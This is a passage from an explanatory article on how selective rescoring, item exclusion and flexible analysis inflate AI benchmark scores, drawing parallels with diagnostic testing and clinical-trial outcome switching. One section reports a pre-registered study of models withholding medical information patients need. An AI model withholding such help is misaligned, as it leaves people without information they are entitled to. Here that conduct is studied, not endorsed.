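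Discrepant resolution is an even closer parallel to rescoring. A laboratory compares a new test with an older, imperfect one, then uses a further method to settle only the cases where the two disagree. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, gives an example with 220 patients. The two tests agree on 211 of them (95.9%). The laboratory checks the nine disagreements against the reference standard, which matches the new test in eight, and the agreement rises to 219 of 220 (99.5%). However, both tests were wrong about seven of the original 211 patients, so the new test was right about only 212 patients (96.4%).

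In an AI evaluation, the answer key replaces the older test, and the seven shared errors correspond to the false acceptances. The guidance calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" and notes that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would improve the apparent result. Doing so for the 290 rejections in the arithmetic example would raise the score from 71.0% to 85.5% on average. A higher score after a failures-only audit is therefore no evidence that the reviewers ruled well.

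In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a new test for one cause of pneumonia initially had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity (the share of uninfected samples it correctly cleared) of 96%. Both figures rose to 100% after the laboratory retested the samples on which the methods disagreed. Verification bias in general was common for a long time. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another that found it, unnoticed by the researchers, in 26% of 145 studies. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that methodologists now advise against resolving only the discrepancies.

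Another form of this distortion arises when researchers verify some patients with one method and the rest with another. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, if the patients who tested positive get the better method, the test will look too good at both detecting disease and ruling it out. An AI audit in which experts judge the failures and a program judges the successes has much the same structure.

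The usual remedy is to verify some of the cases nobody had reason to doubt. The FDA asks for a reference standard on at least some of the patients on whom the two tests agreed, and a random sample is enough. For an AI evaluation, this means rereading the rejected outputs and a random sample of the accepted ones, then using that sample to estimate how many false acceptances the whole set contains.

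The sample needs to be large enough to give a precise correction. In the screening example, Cronin and Vickers show that finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. When they simulated studies of 5,000 patients with 10% verified, the corrected estimates were about as precise as those from 100 fully verified patients. Accuracy scores are less fragile than sensitivity, but a team that rereads 40 accepted outputs and finds nothing wrong still can't rule out that about 7% of all the accepted outputs are false.

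### Dropping the questions that one model failed

Reviewers who find an ambiguous question often remove it, and this can create a score difference between models that perform equally well. Suppose a benchmark has 900 sound items and 100 ambiguous ones. Models A and B each pass 70% of the sound items. Each also passes half of the ambiguous ones, depending on which reading it happens to choose, and the two models' choices are independent. Both therefore score 68%. A's developer then reviews A's failures, correctly identifies the 50 ambiguous items among them, and has those items removed for all models.

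| Items kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 680 (68.0%) | 680 (68.0%) |
| 950, without the ambiguous items that A failed | 680 (71.6%) | 655 (68.9%) |
| 900, without any ambiguous items | 630 (70.0%) | 630 (70.0%) |

Model A loses no successes, because it failed every item that was dropped. Model B loses 25. The remaining 50 ambiguous items are all ones that A passed, so they raise its score slightly. A now leads by 2.6 points, even though every exclusion was justified and the new list applied to both models. Removing all 100 ambiguous items would have kept the models level, but to find them the reviewers would have had to read the questions without regard to which model failed them.

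A scorer can also exclude questions automatically, depending on the model's output. The official scorer for ConditionalQA leaves unanswered questions out of the average. Xiao and Cai gave 285 ConditionalQA questions to three models. Haiku 5.5 returned a usable answer to all of them, while GPT6 Luna left 24 missing and Gemma 4 31B left 53. The official scores were 58.6% for Haiku, 58.0% for Gemma and 52.3% for Luna. Counting missing answers as zero leaves Haiku's score unchanged but lowers Luna's to 47.9% and Gemma's to 47.2%, which puts Gemma eleven points behind Haiku and just below Luna. Some answers may be missing because of formatting problems rather than because the model didn't know them.

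Excluding questions can also change rankings on larger benchmarks. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses BenchMarker, an automated system that flags badly written multiple-choice questions. Removing the flagged questions changed the ranking of models more than removing questions at random did. The flagged questions may also have differed in subject or difficulty, so bad writing may not be the only reason. Repairing questions instead of removing them can introduce new flaws. When AI models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but BenchMarker detected new flaws in 56–68% of the rewritten questions. Repaired questions therefore need to be checked again, whatever prompted the repair.

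The effect of a review depends on whose failures trigger it. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematical questions, could inspect every question and the models' answers to it. An AI model then reviewed the whole set, and the authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved. This last stage did not single out any one model's failures, and the earlier stages had covered successes as well. A different problem is that many contributors revised questions, and sometimes answers, after seeing the models' replies. Such revisions correct real mistakes, but they can also bring the answer key closer to the answers of the models being tested.

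### The Yale re-grading of six physics benchmarks

A large audit from September 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, has most of these difficulties but also some good safeguards. Ali Ansari and colleagues, mostly at Yale University, used physicists' reviews to argue that benchmarks greatly understate what the best models can do. Three of the six benchmarks (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) draw on existing exercises and examinations. Experts wrote the other three, which are HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-style challenges).

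For HLE-Physics and the three sets from public sources, the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol determined which questions the physicists reviewed. The model had up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question, and one at each question in the other two sets. Only the 250 questions on which the original grader had accepted no attempt went to review, which left the 252 questions with an accepted answer unchecked.

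Physics PhD students reviewed the 250 questions. For each one, they saw the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. They chose between "benchmark error", "grader error" and "model error", so they could tell that the grader had rejected the response. Hiding the model's name would have made little difference, since all the responses came from one model. The AI review may have mattered more, because it gave the reviewers a verdict before they had reached their own.

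They blamed the benchmark or the grader for 238 of the 250 failures (95.2%), including 148 of the 152 from the public-source sets. Of the 56 disagreements between paired reviewers, 34 were only about whether to blame the question or the grader. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. A third review settled every dispute. Only 12 failures in the whole audit ended up as model errors, so at least ten of those 22 close calls must have been settled in the model's favour. Careful work could still produce that result.

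The 95% figure is also easy to misread because it depends on the model as much as on the benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 100 are so faulty that no model can pass them. A strong model that misses 5% of the sound questions will fail 145 in total, and faulty questions will account for 69% of those failures. A weak model that misses half of the sound questions will fail 550, and faulty questions will account for 18%. On the same benchmark, a better model will have a larger share of its failures come from faulty questions.

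After the review, the Yale team dropped the faulty questions from these four sets. HLE-Physics shrank from 202 questions to 116, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score, averaged over four attempts per question, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The score rose because the total number of attempts fell from 808 to 464, while the number of accepted attempts fell only from 382 to 365. GPT-5.6-Sol had already passed 104 of the 116 remaining questions in the run that selected questions for review.

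Counting every dropped question as a failure shows how far each rise depends on exclusions. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Sol, using counts calculated from the published percentages. For CritPt, the last column also includes 14 challenges that the team did not audit.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Before | After | After, with dropped questions counted as failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
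| PHYBench | Failures only | 106 of 400 (26.5%) | 314 of 348 (90.2%) | 78.5% |
| PRISM-Physics | Failures only | 52 of 400 (13.0%) | 280 of 296 (94.6%) | 70.0% |
| UGPhysics | Failures only | 332 of 400 (83.0%) | 302 of 328 (92.1%) | 75.5% |
| HLE-Physics | Failures only | 382 of 808 (47.3%) | 365 of 464 (78.7%) | 45.2% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 122 of 200 (61.0%) | 171 of 196 (87.2%) | 85.5% |
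| CritPt | 56 of 70, whatever the result | 113 of 350 (32.3%) | 189 of 216 (87.5%) | 67.5% |

Even under this assumption, the score rises steeply on four of the benchmarks, but it falls on UGPhysics and HLE-Physics. The assumption is certainly too harsh, because a wrong reference answer is not the model's fault, and the Yale team reports that the model often solved such questions correctly. Crediting every attempt at the 86 dropped HLE-Physics questions would give 87.7%. The HLE-Physics score therefore lies between 45% and 88%, depending on how one treats the dropped questions, which make up 43% of the original test. The FDA suggests a similar pair of calculations for medical tests with equivocal results, one counting them all as positive and the other counting them all as negative.

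The exclusions may also have helped GPT-5.6-Sol against its rivals, as in the example of models A and B. On HLE-Physics, its number of accepted attempts fell by 4%, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11% for Kimi K3. Its lead over Fable 5 grew from a quarter of a point to three points. On UGPhysics, Gemini led by 3.5 points before the audit and trailed by 1.2 afterwards. Chance could explain these small differences, and GPT-5.6-Sol also finished first on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, where its failures were not used to select the questions. It may be the best of these models at physics, but the four failures-only sets are poor evidence for that.

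Experts read all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and found faults in 30. Before any correction, GPT-5.6-Sol had passed 36 of the 50 at least once in four attempts. An audit of only the 14 questions it failed every time would have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty ones. A faulty question doesn't always lead to a wrong grade, and correcting all 30 still raised the score by 26 points, so false rejections clearly outweighed false acceptances on this benchmark. Nobody knows whether the same is true of the 252 unreviewed questions.

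The audit was better than a simple rereading of failures in several ways. The runs that selected questions for review were separate from the runs that produced the scores, so GPT-5.6-Sol had to answer the retained questions again and got no credit for lucky passes in the selection run. The new grader also marked every answer to the retained questions, including those the old grader had accepted. This could have lowered scores, although when the new grader accepted an answer, the team did not check whether the retained reference answer was itself correct.

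The reviewers of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt worked more independently than the PhD students did. The protocol asked them to outline their own approach to each problem before reading any reference solution. CritPt's official solutions are not public, so the reviewers derived the answers themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against their answers on the 56 challenges they covered, before they repaired any questions. If it had failed all 14 of the others, it would still have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis had reported. However, each problem had only one reviewer, and reviewers could use AI tools, which may make the same mistakes as the tested models. Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems and measured 88.4% for its Claude Fable 5.1. The model and question set were different and Anthropic has a stake in the result, but it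 is consistent with the reviewers' finding.

The study's main conclusion, that several physics benchmarks badly understated what the models could do, therefore still holds. The evidence from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt does not depend on selecting failures. PRISM-Physics also supports the conclusion, because the reviewers found 48 correct answers among the 74 that its grader had rejected. The model therefore got at least 48 of 100 questions right on its first attempt, even if all 26 accepted answers were wrong, while the grader had credited it with only 26.

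The exact scores and model rankings are much less reliable on the four sets where reviewers checked only the failures. The reviewers wrote 446 reviews of rejected answers. Another 50 reviews, covering a random sample of accepted answers, would have added about a tenth to the work and given a first estimate of how many wrong answers were accepted.

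## How do reasonable choices add up to a biased result, and does pre-registration help?

A team that rereads both accepted and rejected outputs avoids the bias of a one-sided audit. It still has to decide which suspected bug to investigate first, which grader to believe when two disagree, whether to count a blank output as a failure, and when to stop looking. Even if each decision is reasonable, the final score can be too high when the people deciding know the score and would have chosen differently had it been better. Psychologists and statisticians described this mechanism in the early 2010s. Pre-registration is their best-known remedy, and a few AI evaluations have now tried it.

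### The garden of forking paths

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken (2013), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, argued that researchers can produce false findings even if they run only one analysis. Their hypothetical researcher wants to know whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem when it concerns health care or the military. The researcher could explain an effect found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. After looking at the data, the researcher runs the one comparison that seems natural and gets a significant result, meaning one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

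That 5% holds only if the researcher would have run the same comparison whatever the data looked like. Here, different data would have suggested a different comparison that seemed just as natural. The risk of a false finding therefore depends on all the comparisons the researcher might have run, including those they didn't.

Rescoring works the same way. Suppose a model scores 84.0% on the shop benchmark and a rival scores 84.6%. The developer reads the logs, finds a real bug in the grader, fixes it and reports 85.0%. The developer made only one correction, and it was right. But if the model had started ahead, nobody would have read the logs, and if fixing the first bug had lowered the score, the developer would probably have kept looking for others.

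In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated thousands of experiments with no real effect to measure how quickly such freedoms add up. Each experiment started with 20 participants per group, and an imaginary researcher reported whichever analysis came out significant.

| What the researcher may do | Experiments with a false "significant" result |
|---|---|
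| Nothing beyond one fixed test | 5% |
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for the participants' sex, or let the effect differ by sex | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three experimental conditions, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| All four of these | 60.7% |

No single freedom did much more than double the error rate, but together they multiplied it by twelve. In another simulation, the freedom to decide when to stop collecting data produced false findings 22% of the time on its own. The researcher began with 10 participants per group, retested after adding each new participant to each group, and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 per group. Simmons and his colleagues also used the same freedoms in an experiment with real students and "found" that listening to the Beatles' "When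 I'm Sixty-Four" had made them almost a year and a half younger.

Analysts also disagree when they have no stake in the answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for players with dark skin) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and most of the choices were easy to defend.

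Variation of this kind is uncertainty. It becomes bias when one party sees several of the possible answers and can choose which to publish.

### Five optional fixes

Suppose a developer has five possible fixes to an evaluation, such as a more tolerant answer parser or an extra attempt after a timeout, and either making or skipping each one is defensible. Each fix shifts the score by an independent random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. If the shifts are +1.2, −0.4, +0.3, −1.5 and +0.6, applying all five raises the score by 0.2 points, while applying only the three with positive shifts raises it by 2.1.

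That outcome is typical. If X is the shift from one fix, a developer who keeps the fix only when it helps gains X when X is positive and nothing otherwise. If X is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, this gain averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40 points. Five fixes therefore add about 2.0 points on average, although none of them tends to raise the score. If all five fixes are right, the selective score still exceeds the correct score, which has all five applied, by about two points on average.

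Other ways of choosing do less damage:

| What the developer does | Average change | Chance that the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Applies all five fixes | 0 | 50% |
| Applies them in a fixed order and stops once the score is above the original | 0 | 75% |
| Applies all five or none, whichever scores higher | +0.9 | 50% |
| Applies them in a fixed order, then returns to the best version so far | +1.3 | 75% |
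| Keeps each fix that raises the score | +2.0 | 97% |

In the second row, stopping once ahead makes an improvement much more likely but doesn't raise the average, because a developer who never gets ahead ends up with a loss, and these losses cancel the more frequent gains. If the developer can also go back to an earlier version, the losses disappear and the average rises too.

Two points are enough to change many rankings. If two models start with equal scores and only one developer looks for helpful fixes, that developer's model will lead 31 times out of 32. The inflation grows with the number and size of the fixes, so ten fixes with a standard deviation of half a point give the same two points. The example shows that selection alone can produce a lead, even when every fix is as likely to hurt as to help. Real fixes are less regular. On FrontierMath, for example, almost every corrected answer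 should raise scores.

### Which grader to trust

The choice of grader can affect every answer at once. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician reviewed them all twice. The team edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for a grader that compares final answers, for instance because they asked for a proof or referred to a missing figure. Five models then answered the other 4,181, and two AI judges, the original benchmark's Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini, marked the answers.

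Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest problems, where the judges differed most, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking 3.9 points higher, so the choice of judge changed the gap between these two models by almost 16 points. A developer could have defended using Omni-Judge as the official grader or GPT-5 mini as the more modern one.

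Omni-Judge turned out to be the less accurate judge. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. In 14, the benchmark was at fault, despite the two rounds of cleaning. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. GPT-5's total barely changed between the judges, so Omni-Judge's errors must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out. Ballon and colleagues sampled only GPT-5's answers, so their check gives only indirect support for the large rise in Gemini's score.

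GPT-5 mini, the better judge overall, was wrong on at least one question that Omni-Judge got right. The task was to find all pairs of positive integers that meet a condition, and the reference answer lists only four. GPT-5 gave a general formula that also covers others, such as 9 and 2. GPT-5 mini rejected this correct answer because it was instructed to treat the reference as right, while Omni-Judge accepted it. Anyone free to choose a different judge for each question could find a respectable reason for almost any ruling.

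### A physics key that changed after the runs

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. Each agent tried the set once with web search and once without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with web search and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times.

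After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two prompts had not fully specified their conventions, the definitions physicists must share for their numbers to match. Chandra and colleagues kept both problems and revised the answer key to allow the conventions the agents had used. They disclose this and warn that other ambiguities may remain.

The change is fair to the agents tested, since an answer in an unstated but valid convention isn't wrong. But it could only add marks, and it fitted the key to one set of answers, so a later agent that picks another valid convention may lose the mark. The effect on the main result is limited. Two problems are worth four points, so without them GPT-6 Astra would have 47, still one more than Opus 5.5's published total. Without web search the two agents tied, so a single problem would decide their order.

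GPT-6 Astra's score on this benchmark rose to 98% after the researchers reviewed several more answers they had first marked wrong. They consulted the problems' contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every one of these cases the model's answer matched the corrected solution. A widely shared claim says the score rose because the model disputed the experts, but Chandra and colleagues report that the researchers reopened the cases and the model did not dispute anything. They don't give the earlier score. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so if "several" means at least three, the first marking gave 92% or less.

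The corrected score is probably close to the truth. Agreement on a number that nobody could guess is strong evidence. There was also no obvious motive to favour OpenAI's model, since one of the project's two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, whose model came third. But apparent failures prompted the recheck, so it would have missed any wrong reference answer that GPT-6 Astra had matched. Such a match is unlikely but possible, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems. The evidence would also have been stronger if contributors had reworked the disputed problems without seeing the model's answers.

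Chance adds more uncertainty than any of this. In a single run of 50 problems, 49 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%.

### What registration did in three AI evaluations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked whether the harness around a model changes its scores on safety tests, such as those for social bias or for flattering the user's opinions. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules, statistical model and a two-point margin for negligible differences. The analysis covered 60,112 responses from six models. A harness that split each question into parts lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Two other harnesses, one with simple tools and one with a second model call acting as critic, each lowered it by 0.8 points, which is within the margin.

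The published log of deviations has nine entries. In four of them, the final version followed the registration after all. Other deviations included a different regression model, a sixth AI model added to the original five, and an output limit that a configuration error had set too low for some runs. Gringras also used an addendum to replace a registered set of questions about flattery that turned out to test something else.

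Such a list tells readers what to check, though it could make a study look careless. GPT-5.2 did not support the registered temperature setting, so Gringras repeated the analysis without that model and found a large effect of 7.4 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had helped build the software, and excluding that model gave an effect of 5.6 points. The main finding held in both reruns, but the two small effects were no longer statistically significant, so those findings depend on which models the study includes.

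Even a reasonable scoring rule can change a model's result substantially. One registered rule was to score the last answer when a response contained more than one. This made little difference to most models, but Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, and the rule raised its accuracy in one condition of a bias test from 76.7% to 93.0%. The rule is clearly sensible, but someone choosing it after seeing both numbers would also have been deciding whether to add about 16 percentage points to one model's score.

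The same study contains a false finding that registration did not prevent. In a later, exploratory comparison of two commercial agent frameworks, scores on a test of factual recall differed by 48 points. The scorer looked for a single capital letter as the answer, so when a response began with a phrase like "I can determine that", it recorded the pronoun "I" as the chosen option. Almost all of these errors affected one framework, whose responses averaged 765 characters, while the other's averaged a single letter. Fixing the scorer reduced the gap to 15 points.

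This mistake would not have happened with the registered scorer, which accepted only letters that stood for real options. Gringras had written the exploratory scorer later and under more time pressure. Gringras found the bug by reading raw responses next to their scores; nothing in the registration exposed it. The same check revealed a second bug. The software had left the answer options out of some prompts, which made it look as if no model ever chose "unknown". Both false results had plausible explanations and would have been easy to publish.

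*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is a pre-registered study of whether models withhold medical information that a patient needs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each response for "omission harm" from 0 (a workable way forward) to 4 (no engagement). The first hypothesis was that each of the six models would have a median score above 0.5.

Eighteen of GPT-5.2's 125 graded responses were blank. The published analysis scores each blank as 4, and all six models pass the test. The registered plan was to exclude blanks and average the responses to each scenario before testing. Under that plan, five models pass and GPT-5.2 fails, with a p-value of 0.08 against a limit of 0.05. Because the two analyses differ in two respects, the blanks may not explain the whole change. The blanks do explain a reversal in the study's comparison of what models tell patients and physicians. GPT-5.2 appears to withhold more from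 physicians, by 0.52 points, when blanks are scored as 4, but more from patients, by 0.41 points, when they are excluded.

Either treatment of the blank responses is reasonable. A blank response gives the user no help, but 85 of the 86 blanks in the main run had used up the study's limit on output length, so the settings may have caused them. Pre-registration can't determine which treatment is better, but it does show which one the researcher chose before the results were in. Here, the departure from that choice favoured the hypothesis.

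A more serious departure is that Gringras did not compare the AI grader with physicians, although the registration required this and called for a revised grading prompt if they agreed too little. Instead, two physicians checked a second, more lenient AI judge, using that judge's own rubric. Only seven of the responses they read also had scores from the main grader. Those scores averaged 1.43, compared with 0.14 and 0.00 from the physicians. Seven responses under a different rubric prove little, but the gap is a reason to want the missing check. The choice of grader also affects which model looks worst. Claude Opus 4.6's grades of its own responses showed it withholding more from patients by 0.65 points, while the second judge's grades showed a difference of 0.06. For Llama 4, the two judges' grades showed differences of 0.38 and 0.83.

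Readers know all this because the paper describes both the registered plan and what happened. It also reports its failed predictions, including that models with more safety training would show a larger difference between patients and physicians.

Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *ValueBlindBench*, used registration differently, to fix how closely AI judges must agree before anyone may publish a claim based on their scores. Three judges rated written reasons for investment decisions. Their agreement was measured by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The rules allow a headline claim at 0.4 or more, only a comment on the method between 0.2 and 0.4, and no ranking below 0.2. Overall agreement was 0.72, but it was only 0.2022 on one criterion, awareness of constraints, so that criterion could not be used for a headline claim. The thresholds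 are arbitrary, but they were set in advance, so nobody could move them to suit the result. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. The judges also marked short, correct explanations 2.81 points lower than ordinary ones on a five-point scale.

### Objections to pre-registration

In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), Anders Søgaard, Daniel Hershcovich and Miryam de Lhoneux present the cases for and against preregistration as a dialogue. They are responding to an earlier proposal that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, should preregister their studies. Several of the concerns they raise apply directly to correcting benchmarks.

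Researchers can't list a benchmark's flaws in advance, but they can pre-register how they will handle any they find. Their plan can state what will happen to any question that proves ambiguous, and who will check which outputs. If the physics team had known that two of its prompts were ambiguous, it would have rewritten them. A rule such as "drop it for every agent" or "rewrite it and run every agent again" would have covered both problems anyway.

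The registered rules won't cover every surprise. When they don't, the team has to depart from the plan and say so, because it would be absurd to keep using a scorer with a known bug just because it was registered. Publishing the score under the registered rule next to the corrected one takes almost no extra work and shows readers how the departure changed the score.

Søgaard and his colleagues also raise the concern that registration could push a field towards confirming hypotheses and make researchers less willing to take risks. This is a real drawback for evaluators, who find many of their bugs by exploring odd outputs. Much of the answer, also in their dialogue, is that researchers must be free to reclassify a hypothesis as exploratory. In Gringras's work on harnesses, for example, the main results suggested that the 7.3-point drop might come from lost answer options and not from less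 safe behaviour. Gringras then designed a follow-up experiment, froze its design before collecting the data, and labelled it exploratory throughout. Asking the same questions with and without answer options changed scores on three safety tests by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras still reported this result, which is arguably the most useful in the paper, under the exploratory label.

The hardest objection to answer is that registration can become a formality. The dialogue discusses researchers who form their hypotheses after they know the results, and AI evaluation makes this unusually easy. A clinical trial takes years, but a developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon and, if the score is good, register the plan the next morning. The date stamp proves when someone filed the plan, but not that the test was still to be run. The evidence is stronger when the test uses something the developer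 could not have had at the time, such as questions that an outside body keeps secret or a rival model that is not yet public.

Registration may also give a study more credibility than it deserves, and one point made in the dialogue is that it could even increase p-hacking, the search for an analysis that gives a significant result. *IatroBench* has "Pre-Registered" in its title, but more than two-thirds of the scores behind its main results come from a pilot that the registration had excluded. Gringras discloses this, but a reader who sees only the title will not know it. Medicine has found that a registered plan offers little protection if nobody compares it with the finished report.

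These objections are stronger against registering all AI research than against registering corrections. Exploratory research is supposed to change direction, but a capability claim is a definite statement about a named model and a named test. The people who make such claims often benefit from a higher score, and they lose little by stating their scoring rules beforehand.

### Reporting every defensible choice

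Pre-registration commits a team to one analysis, and a specification curve shows the results of the other reasonable ones. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) describe the method in *Specification Curve Analysis*. Researchers list the reasonable options at each decision, compute the result for every valid combination, and plot the results in order of size, showing the choices behind each one. They can then test whether the whole set of results would be surprising if there were no real effect.

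Suppose evaluators comparing models A and B face three decisions, each with two options. The table gives invented figures for A's lead over B, in points, under all eight combinations.

| Grader | Blank outputs | Disputed questions kept | Disputed questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Counted as wrong | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Strict | Left out | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Lenient | Counted as wrong | +0.9 | +0.2 |
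| Lenient | Left out | +1.9 | +1.2 |

A's developer could announce that A leads by 1.9 points, and B's developer could announce that B leads by 1.2, each correctly reporting the result of a defensible analysis. The full table shows A ahead in five of the eight combinations, with a median lead of about a third of a point, which is too little to support either announcement. The five optional fixes allow 32 combinations, and the highest and lowest scores are four points apart on average.

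Gringras's harness study includes two real curves. One covers 18 combinations of three choices: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat answers the scorer could not read. The harness that split up questions lowered safety significantly in all 18. The other curve covers 384 combinations of nine choices, using five of the models. For the harness with a critic, 74.2% of these combinations showed a significant improvement in safety, although the main analysis had found a small decline. The different set of models may explain some of this difference, but a reader who saw only the main result would not know that so many other analyses point the opposite way.

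However, the number of combinations on each side doesn't show which side is right. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini would each supply half the combinations in a curve for Omni-MATH, even though one of them is wrong in nearly all the disagreements that mathematicians checked. Where evidence can show that one option is better, evaluators should use only that option.

A curve also covers only the choices someone thought to list. Gringras's did not reveal the parsing bug behind the 48-point gap. Choosing what to list is itself a forking path, since leaving out an awkward option can make a fragile result look solid. The registered plan for that study named 29 choices and between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations, but Gringras ran only 18 choices and 384 combinations. Readers can see this difference only because the plan was filed before the results.

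## What happens when the measure is changed after the results are known?

Gringras disclosed where the finished analyses departed from the registered plans. Clinical trial researchers often don't, so outsiders have to find the departures. Outcome switching means reporting a different measure from the one specified in advance without saying so, and auditors in medicine have been counting cases of it for two decades. In 2026, three disputes over AI scores raised a similar suspicion, and a dated record would have answered some of the questions in each.

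### How auditors find a switched outcome

A clinical trial measures many outcomes. The researchers choose one or two as primary, which decide whether the treatment counts as a success, and treat the rest as secondary. They record both kinds in the protocol, the trial's full plan, and usually in a shorter entry in a public registry. Leading journals require registration for trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005. ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, keeps a dated copy of every version of an entry.

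An auditor takes the last version filed before the trial began, lists its outcomes and looks for each one in the published article. The auditor then lists every outcome in the article and looks for it in the plan. For an invented trial of a painkiller, the comparison might come out like this:

| Outcome | Registry entry | Published article | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at 12 weeks | Primary | Secondary | Demoted |
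| Pain at 4 weeks | Absent | Primary | Added, as primary |
| Days off work | Secondary | Absent | Missing |
| Sleep quality | Secondary | Secondary | Correctly reported |
| Walking distance | Absent | Secondary | Added |

Every number in this article could be accurate, but readers will think the researchers set out to test pain relief at four weeks, when they may have made it the main measure later because it gave the best result. If so, declaring the change would have been enough to avoid misleading readers. CONSORT, a reporting guideline that the major medical journals endorse, allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial has started, as long as they report the changes and give reasons.

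Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, is a well-known case. *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) reports that the drug showed no significant benefit on any of the eight outcomes in the protocol. The researchers tested at least 19 other outcomes. Four of the 27 favoured the drug, and the researchers described it as effective.

### From Chan's protocols to COMPare's letters

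*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (An-Wen Chan and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials with the 122 resulting articles. Ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of the trials, the investigators had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome.

Authors were also more likely to report a result in full, with enough data for others to reuse, if it was statistically significant. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for other results among measures of benefit, and 4.7 times as high among measures of harm. A ratio of 2.4 could mean, for example, that authors fully reported 62% of their significant results and 40% of the others. When Chan's team asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported, 42 of the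 49 who answered said they had not, although the documents showed that they had.

In *COMPare*, Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) tried to correct such articles as they appeared. For six weeks they checked every trial published in five leading journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Only nine of the 67 trials needed no correction. Together, the trial reports omitted 354 outcomes that had been specified and added 357 others without disclosing the change. On average, a trial correctly reported 76% of its primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones.

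The team sent a letter to the journal about each of the other 58 trials and put its coding sheets online. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, but *JAMA* and *NEJM* published none of the letters they received, while *The BMJ* and *Annals* published all of theirs.

Some of the replies had merit. Editors at *Annals* objected that a registry entry is not always a complete record and that the outcome chosen in advance can be a poor one. Goldacre's team found a public pre-trial protocol for only 29 of the 67 trials and used the registry for the rest, so some outcomes it counted as added may have been in a protocol it couldn't see. Researchers also sometimes learn of a better measure while a trial is running. But neither point explains why the researchers did not mention the change.

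Several trial authors defended outcomes they chose after the trial began. Such a choice is defensible if nobody had yet seen the results by treatment group, because the data could not have influenced it. Readers need the date of the change to judge that. Other authors argued that readers should trust them, which is hard to accept after Chan's survey.

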